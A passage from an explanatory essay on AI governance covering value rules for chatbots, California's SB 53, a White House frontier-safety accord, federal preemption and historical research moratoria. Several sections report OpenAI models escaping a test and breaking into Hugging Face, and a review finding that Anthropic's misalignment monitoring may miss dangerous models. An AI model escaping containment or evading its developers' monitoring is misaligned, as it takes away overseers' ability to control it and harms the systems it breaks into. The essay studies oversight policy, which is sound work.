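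Nobody appears to have measured how the US order changed models' answers. Doing so would be difficult because companies release new versions every few months and change many things at once. The best available evidence comes from *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025), in which about 10,000 Americans judged answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, thought most of the models leaned left. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, respondents saw less slant.

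This supports the order's defenders, because it means people of different politics can partly agree on what slant looks like and developers can reduce it with little effort. But the study measured readers' perceptions, and an answer that avoids an unwelcome fact might seem more neutral to both sides and still be worse. A test of neutrality should therefore be paired with a separate test of accuracy.

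### Whose values

Two philosophical claims cast doubt on both policies. The first is that no single set of civic values exists for a model to follow, since even people within one country disagree about authority, religion and free speech. Disagreement alone doesn't prove this claim, because one side could be mistaken. The second, deeper claim comes from Isaiah Berlin, who argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that basic values such as liberty and equality can conflict, and that no common measure settles every such conflict.

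The philosopher Joseph Raz later gave a way to recognise such cases. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a riot in their city. One answer is candid but may inflame people, and another is calming but leaves out details. A thoughtful person might think neither is better. If the two were exactly equal in value, adding a useful fact to the candid answer would make it better than the calming one. Many people would still hesitate to call it better, which suggests that the answers were never equal and that no single scale ranks them.

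China's 90 percent threshold needs a common scale for different harms, because a leaked trade secret and a call for ethnic hatred each count as one failed answer. The technical standard requires at least 50 questions on each political and discrimination risk and at least 20 on each of the others, but it doesn't explain the ratio. The American requirement has the same problem where truth-seeking conflicts with neutrality, because the order doesn't rank them. A model still has to give some answer, so the practical issue is whether a government can justify a requirement to people who rank values differently.

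John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that people with different religions and philosophies can endorse the same political principles for their own reasons, which he called an overlapping consensus. A Catholic may value honest public information because lying is a sin, and a utilitarian because it helps people make better decisions. Truth-seeking is therefore a good candidate for such a consensus. Neutrality is a poorer one, because the dispute over DEI is partly about which views are reasonable enough to deserve neutral treatment. In China, the twelve values might win wide agreement as words, but the rule against inciting the overthrow of the socialist system makes it impossible to tell whether people agree or are afraid to object. Rawls held that people who think freely come to different views, and that only the oppressive use of state power can keep a whole society committed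 to one comprehensive doctrine.

Under Cass Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorised agreement, people can agree on a particular result without sharing any principle behind it. Almost nobody, whatever their politics, wants a model to draw the Founding Fathers inaccurately when a pupil asks for a historical picture. Much of the Chinese list of risks, including privacy, defamation and sex discrimination, would also find support in Brussels or Washington. The approach works well for such cases but fails for "harming the national image" and "unsolicited ideological content", where people may accept the words but disagree about nearly every application. The GSA's retreat to "reasonable efforts" ended much of the argument over the text, but postponed the argument about particular answers until a contracting officer has to judge one.

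Human rights offer a firmer limit, and the EU's AI Act uses them as the basis for its bans. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone a right to seek and receive information, which a state may restrict only by law and only where necessary for purposes such as national security or the rights of others. A ban on inciting ethnic hatred easily meets that test, but a ban on harming the national image doesn't, because preventing embarrassment isn't one of the permitted purposes. However, China has signed the covenant without ratifying it, so this argument has moral but little legal force there. It also has little bearing on the US order, since a government that declines to buy a chatbot doesn't stop anyone else from using it.

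People who disagree about values might still agree on a fair way to decide. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends majority voting because it gives each person's view equal weight. The US order does fairly well by this test. Voters elected the president who signed it and can replace him with someone who revokes it, though Congress never voted on it. The GSA also took two rounds of public comments and changed its text substantially. China published a draft of its technical standard, and the drafters included universities, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, but citizens can't vote out the party whose values the standard protects. Even in a democracy, a majority could lawfully demand models that flatter it instead of neutral ones, so there needs to be some limit on what election winners can require.

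Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that developers could train a model to share the values of a techno-optimist, a religious traditionalist or a single-party official, but should not aim for any of these. They propose that models be competent, accurate, honest and lawful everywhere, and adapt to local values only within those limits. Lawfulness is the difficult part, because a law can require dishonesty. Kazeev and Phan accept that developers will obey laws that require a model to omit something, as long as the developers disclose the omission where they can. They treat laws that compel a model to assert falsehoods as different in kind.

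That distinction helps in judging both governments. When a model refuses to discuss a banned subject, the user knows something has been omitted. An answer that repeats an official falsehood is worse, because the user may believe it. China's limit on refusals can push developers from omissions toward falsehoods, since a model that may not decline a question about the political system has to give an answer officials will accept. The US order doesn't require any particular falsehood, and its truth-seeking requirement forbids them, but pressure to avoid "ideological" content could still produce omissions. Vought's memo lets agencies ask vendors which changes they made to comply with foreign governments' rules, but has no similar provision for changes made to satisfy the US government. Neither government requires developers to publish a list of such changes.

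## Frontier safety by statute and by "morally binding" promise

California's SB 53 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence share the moral aim of protecting people from a catastrophe involving frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. SB 53 is a statute, and a court can fine a company that breaks it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The accord is a two-page promise that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026.

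### From preventing harm to publishing plans

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm" and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or comparably grave harm. Developers would also have had to be able to shut a model down and to hire an independent auditor every year.

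Newsom objected that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He then asked a group of researchers for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended more transparency.

SB 53 followed that advice. A developer with a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The act protects employees who report serious dangers.

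A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes harm spread across separate incidents, however large the total. If a model swindled 5,000 people out of $300,000 each in unconnected frauds, the $1.5 billion in losses would not meet it.

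SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it writes for itself, and the state enforces this, but the law doesn't forbid anyone to release a dangerous model. Awkwardly, a cautious company that commits to ten tests risks a fine for skipping one, while a careless rival that commits to two and runs both has complied.

Technology industry lobbying weakened California's SB 53 in the legislature, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final one doesn't. New York's RAISE Act was also weakened. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

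| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (due to take effect in January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much as in SB 53 |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | 72 hours |
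| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The attorney general enforces SB 53 and would have enforced SB 1047. Under SB 1047, the fine for a first violation could have reached $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. A $1 million fine under SB 53 is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe it, so the embarrassment of losing a case would probably hurt more.

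### Why the laws count operations and revenue

Legislators worry about models that could attack a power grid on their own or help someone make a weapon. Nobody can reliably measure these abilities before a model exists, but the developer knows beforehand roughly how much computing it will pay for. More computing has generally produced more capable models, so legislators can use the number of computing operations as a proxy for danger.

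A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the 10²⁶ threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, 30,000 chips would need about 96 days and cost about $139 million. Few organisations can afford this, and those that can are unlikely to cross the threshold by accident.

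The proxy gets worse with time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need an eighth as many in two years, and a developer could build its equal without coming under the law. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 therefore also applies to SB 53, which he signed. SB 53 addresses the problem only by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions each year, which the legislature then has to adopt.

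Revenue is a rough measure of whether a developer can afford lawyers and safety staff, but it is almost useless as a measure of danger. A revenue test spares universities and small companies, but it can also spare a rich company that sells little. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product. If such a company trained a model above the compute threshold, SB 53 would require it to publish some basic facts on release and report serious incidents, but not to write a safety framework. The funds available for training would be a better test of size than last year's sales.

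### A break-in that SB 53 didn't cover

California's SB 53 had been in force for months when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, but it didn't cover the hack because it defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). An incident generally counts if it kills or injures someone or causes harm on a catastrophic scale. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

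SB 1047 would probably have covered the break-in. Its list of reportable incidents included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. This seems the better design, because near misses are much more common than disasters and regulators can learn from them with little harm done. Aviation authorities collect reports of near-collisions for the same reason. Wiener, who wrote both bills, calls SB 53's narrower coverage a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

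A separate complaint concerns the part of the law that holds companies to their own frameworks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued in September 2026 that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If that is correct, the case is about as simple as any under SB 53 could be, since the attorney general would only need to compare two sets of documents.

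California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

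Public nuisance is a centuries-old wrong that covers unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, such as safe air or roads. Californian cities and counties used it against makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019. The suit over the break-in gives some support to Dickinson's view that general law can already deal with much of what AI does. Still, it came about four months after OpenAI confirmed the incident, and a court may need years to decide whether careless software testing is a public nuisance.

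A class action over the break-in also relies on older law. It alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer fraud statute and uses SB 53 to argue that the models' autonomy is no defence (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). No court appears to have imposed a fine under SB 53 so far.

### What a risk report can establish

Because SB 53 relies so heavily on disclosure, it matters how much an outsider can learn from what a company publishes. The best test so far is the October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) was low.

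METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mostly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

A hypothetical example shows why that last doubt is serious. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and a company's tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would catch 95 percent of dangerous models, a clean result cuts the chance of danger to about 0.6 percent. If they would catch only 30 percent, it cuts the chance to about 7 percent. A company with either set of tests could truthfully publish that it tested the model and found nothing. Readers therefore need to know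 what share of dangerous models the tests catch, which can only be measured by trying them on models known to be dangerous.

Disclosure was useful here because Anthropic stated a claim and gave its reasons, so METR could find out which reason supported most of the conclusion. That reason was the model's limited capability, which will not last, so the conclusion has to be reconsidered with every stronger model. But the public version left out examples that METR saw, and those examples led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. People who read only the published report would therefore have come away with too favourable an impression. Anthropic chose to give METR access to the examples, and SB 53 doesn't entitle any outside evaluator to that access.

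### Four layers of control

The accord promises some of what the statutes left out. Trump published it on his social media site, Truth Social, and the White House also calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Its starting point is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) quotes it. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should then set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

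1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they found.

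The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The structure resembles the one banks use to manage financial risk, where staff who take risks, staff who check them and auditors all report to the board. Outside audits are the most valuable part. SB 1047 required them, SB 53 dropped them, and the companies have now promised them voluntarily.

Suppose the external auditor at one of these companies finds that its monitoring misses a third of the cases in which a model reaches the internet without permission. The auditor tells the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. If the directors decide to release the model first and fix the monitoring later, they have broken the promise, but none of the four layers brings the matter to a regulator or the public. The company also chooses the auditor. American accounting had a similar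 arrangement until the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor had approved misleading accounts. Congress then created a public board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies, but the accord has no equivalent.

The first two layers also depend on executives heeding safety warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

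### What "morally binding" means without an enforcer

The accord contains no penalty, and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump called the accord "morally binding". When reporters asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that he suggested a committee of about ten people would watch over the enterprise and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement. Five days after the signing, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The accord gives no such body any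 power over the companies.

A promise can be morally binding even if no court enforces it. Someone who promises to look after a neighbour's child has a real obligation, and the neighbour can complain if they break it. But the people the accord is supposed to protect can't see whether the companies are keeping it, and its wording gives them little basis for complaint. Honest people could easily disagree, for example, about whether a company's controls are "robust".

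The promise may gain some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a company that advertises outside audits it never commissioned might be doing so. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of the models, but not the FTC. California's SB 53 offers a firmer route, because a signer that writes the four layers into the safety framework it publishes under the act could be fined up to $1 million for breaking the promise.

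David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Vance argued more broadly for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). This argument has some merit. The companies understand their models better than any agency does, and they can revise a voluntary control in a week, while amending a statute may take a year. The accord also got six rival companies to accept the same outline of good practice.

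The libertarian Cato Institute gave more qualified support. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation but thinks other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it only a start, and the accord itself says it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into "laws or regulations".

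Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission who writes for the Brookings Institution, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). This criticism seems right, and it applies even if every signer is sincere. A company could meet all four layers whether its auditor spends two weeks on one model or works there all year. SB 53 also lets companies write their own frameworks, but the problem is weaker there because they have to publish them. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it.

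### How earlier promises held up

Five of the accord's six signers, all except xAI, had made safety promises to the White House under President Joe Biden. They were among sixteen companies that eventually agreed to eight voluntary commitments, first announced in July 2023, including testing models before release, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated content.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies by dividing each commitment into specific actions and checking for public evidence that the company had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over 50 percent. Companies did worst on securing model weights (the files that contain a trained model) against theft, with an average of 17 percent and eleven companies scoring zero.

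A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so the company may still have acted. A sensible company might keep quiet about how it guards its most valuable files, so the scores probably understate how well companies behaved. But they also show that two years after a public promise, the public often couldn't tell whether a company had kept it.

Companies did slightly better with a more specific promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025. Anyone could see which companies had missed the deadline, but those companies faced no consequences.

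Anthropic's case is more troubling, because the company had made an unusually strong promise and withdrew it openly. In its 2023 policy, it committed to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to make them safe. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. It also said that tests for dangerous capabilities were often ambiguous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone.

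The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A commitment to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before then. Its reasoning is also a strong argument for a statute that binds every developer. SB 53 wouldn't have prevented the withdrawal, because it lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

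Public criticism is the main penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, and Anthropic received a lot of it. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

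The statement came as Anthropic was preparing to go public, when its reputation was worth a lot of money. It is too early to tell whether the criticism will change what the company does. The criticism could also teach other companies the wrong lesson, because Anthropic exposed itself to it by making a promise to pause that it later withdrew, and by publishing a risk report detailed enough for METR to criticise.

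A second international promise came in November, when six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The promise to share alerts is the more useful part, since other signers will notice a broken promise if they learn of an incident from the news. The phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when its promise on testing applies.

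### The bill that failed on the day of the accord

While the executives were having lunch at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass a binding alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). He requested unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected.

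The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have had to put safety plans in place and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Neither SB 53 nor the accord requires developers to give a government body access to a model before release.

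The government already had a voluntary system for reviewing models before release, under Executive Order 14409. In August, Warner and four other Democrats complained that its standards were opaque and its results unpredictable (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

In the Senate floor debate reported by Roll Call, Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies on their way to the largest share offerings in history would put safety ahead of their value. Cruz said he shared the concern about safety but thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also objected to legislating in haste, which is a fair objection because the bill didn't yet have a number when Warner asked the Senate to pass it.

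Some Republicans also supported binding rules. On the same day, Josh Hawley of Missouri called for mandatory testing before release. Cruz himself was working on a catastrophic-risk bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would have given developers a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Newsom had vetoed a similar bill in California two years earlier. The bipartisan talks had stalled by the morning of the accord (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Amodei, who has also proposed federal legislation, signed the accord that afternoon.

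### Whether federal law should override the states

The Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws, which was one obstacle to a deal. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can also forbid states to legislate on a subject at all. A federal law can therefore set a minimum standard that states may exceed (a floor) or prevent them from imposing stricter rules (a ceiling).

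The Trump administration's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2026) asked Congress in March to override state laws that impose "undue burdens". It also argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security. A developer trains one model and sells it in fifty states, so the strictest state can in effect set policy for the other forty-nine, whose voters had no say. Fifty different sets of tests would also take up engineers' time without making anyone much safer.

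The argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general. New York rewrote its act to resemble California's, and a company that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will usually meet California's 15-day deadline too. In the same framework, the White House also recommends that Congress not create a new federal body to make AI rules. If Congress followed both recommendations, it would remove the states' frontier safety laws without creating an agency to regulate in their place.

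A coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute instead asked the Senate for federal minimum standards that states could add to. Its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called for the standards to be mandatory and set by the government, and for independent audits. This would protect existing state laws but would not resolve the companies' complaint about conflicting requirements.

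Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. The Senate rejected an attempt by 99 votes to 1 in 2025, as Senator Warner's office recalled when the White House returned to the idea. Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. The order can't repeal those laws, but states that regulate AI could lose federal funds under it. Schatz and other Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to stop the order from taking effect, according to Maui Now.

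Even the White House's proposal would leave states some power over AI developers, because it would preserve generally applicable state laws, including fraud and consumer protection laws. California could probably still sue OpenAI for public nuisance after a break-in, but it might lose the power to require the company to publish a safety framework beforehand.

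## Earlier halts: genetic engineering, embryo editing and Italy's ChatGPT order

The laws and promises described so far mostly let AI development continue under conditions. Scientists and officials have sometimes gone further and temporarily stopped a technology, and three of those halts offer evidence about whether a halt could work for frontier AI. In 1974 biologists suspended certain experiments in genetic engineering. Since 2015 scientists have tried to stop anyone from starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. In 2023 an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for four weeks.

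### The biologists who stopped their own experiments

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which can cause tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In April 1974 he gathered a small group of leading scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the group published an open letter in *Science* that July.

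According to Time's *Doomsday*, the letter asked for a halt only to experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* says the group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines. The halt was to last until an international conference had assessed the hazards.

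Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Complying was fairly easy. The technique was only a few years old, as Grace notes in a case study of the conference, so few laboratories could use it. Their leaders knew one another, depended on public grants and needed journals to publish their results. Much of the burden also fell on the signers, who included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, the developers of the basic method.

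About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975. They were divided. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to resume work without new rules. Lawyers at the meeting warned that a laboratory could be liable if a worker fell ill, which seems to have made the participants think more seriously. On the last day most participants agreed to let most experiments resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk, and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. The full moratorium had lasted about seven months.

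The NIH turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench (P1) to a sealed facility with airlocks (P4), and three levels of biological containment, which relied on weakened bacteria. At the middle biological level, no more than one in 100 million bacteria carrying the new DNA could survive outside the laboratory. Some experiments with primate DNA required either P4 with the middle biological level or P3 with the strictest biological level. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment.

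A laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH grants. The guidelines didn't bind companies that used their own money, and Congress considered several bills to cover them but passed none. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing a Harvard group to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved one.

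Starting in 1979, the NIH relaxed its guidelines as evidence accumulated that the danger was smaller than people had feared. In one government experiment, researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus.

### What the Asilomar meeting left out

Asilomar's organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists were making public policy in private. Sheila Jasanoff, J. Benjamin Hurlbut and other scholars have since argued that Asilomar replaced the public question of whether and for what purposes people want genetic engineering with a technical question about laboratory safety that only scientists could answer. Commercial interests also got little attention. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November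 1974, during the moratorium.

The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, because 150 people could hardly have settled the ethics of human genetics in four days. But weapons were a serious omission. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar while it was building a secret weapons programme. That programme later engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics, which the 1974 letter had asked everyone not to do. The claim that the moratorium was "universally observed" therefore applies only to open scientific research.

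Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest the organisers could have included more of the public. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents, including a nurse and an engineer, to study the issue. After several months of hearings, the panel unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead with some precautions beyond the NIH's. The panel took longer than the scientists to reach much the same conclusion, but people with no stake in the research had now agreed to let it proceed.

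### A restraint on embryo editing that one scientist ignored

The questions about human genetics that Asilomar set aside became urgent around 2015, because a new tool called CRISPR had made editing genes cheap and fairly precise. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the changes on to later generations. In March 2015, Berg and David Baltimore, who had also signed the 1974 letter, were among the scientists who publicly discouraged starting pregnancies with edited embryos. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared it irresponsible to proceed until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. Laboratory research on embryos could continue.

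Nobody had the authority to decide when there was a consensus, or to punish anyone who went ahead without one. A 2017 report from the US National Academies made the position less clear. It said trials might be permissible under strict criteria, but the Academies couldn't appoint anyone to apply those criteria worldwide.

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the CCR5 gene to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. The medical case was weak because clinics can already remove the virus from sperm before fertilisation. The edits also didn't reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people. A third child from an edited embryo was born in 2019. That December a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally.

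The breach shows that a norm without enforcement can fail even when nearly everyone accepts it. Chinese ministry rules had forbidden such pregnancies since 2003, but the penalties were weak. Several American scientists knew about He's plans, and at least one knew about the pregnancy. Some objected privately, but none stopped him, and they had no obvious body to report him to. The public found out only after the twins were born, when no sanction could undo the edits.

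The norm did have some effect, though. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said openly that he wanted to implant edited embryos. International criticism followed, Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and no pregnancy is known to have resulted. Public disapproval seems to deter people who announce their plans or care what their colleagues think, but it is much less effective against someone who works in secret and expects to be admired afterwards.

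### Calls for a moratorium, and national laws

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. They suggested that no country allow it for five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, discussed the plan internationally for about two years and judged that its society broadly agreed. Their proposal was clearer than the 2015 statement because it named a period and a procedure for ending the halt. Baltimore, however, thought a formal moratorium too rigid for a fast-moving science.

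Governments adopted no such agreement. In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year international moratorium. They had a commercial reason as well as an ethical one, since a scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in treatments for existing patients. But later that year Preventive, a company in San Francisco, announced about $30 million from investors to study whether heritable editing could be made safe.

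National laws are stricter than the international position. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues reported on the policies they had found in 96 countries. Of these countries, 75 prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. Britain makes it a crime to implant an edited embryo. China added a specific crime in 2021, with up to seven years in prison in the gravest cases. The United States has no such crime, but since late 2015 Congress has repeatedly barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials, so none can lawfully go ahead. Congress has never debated this ban at length as a separate law. It is attached to annual spending bills and could lapse if one year's bill left it out.

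### How Italy's order against ChatGPT worked

The Italian halt began with a software bug that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations on 20 March 2023. The bug could also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' payment cards. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

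*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four grounds for the order. OpenAI hadn't told people that it was collecting their data. It had no proper legal basis for using that data to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, whereas the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. The service was supposed to be for people aged 13 or over, but OpenAI didn't check users' ages.

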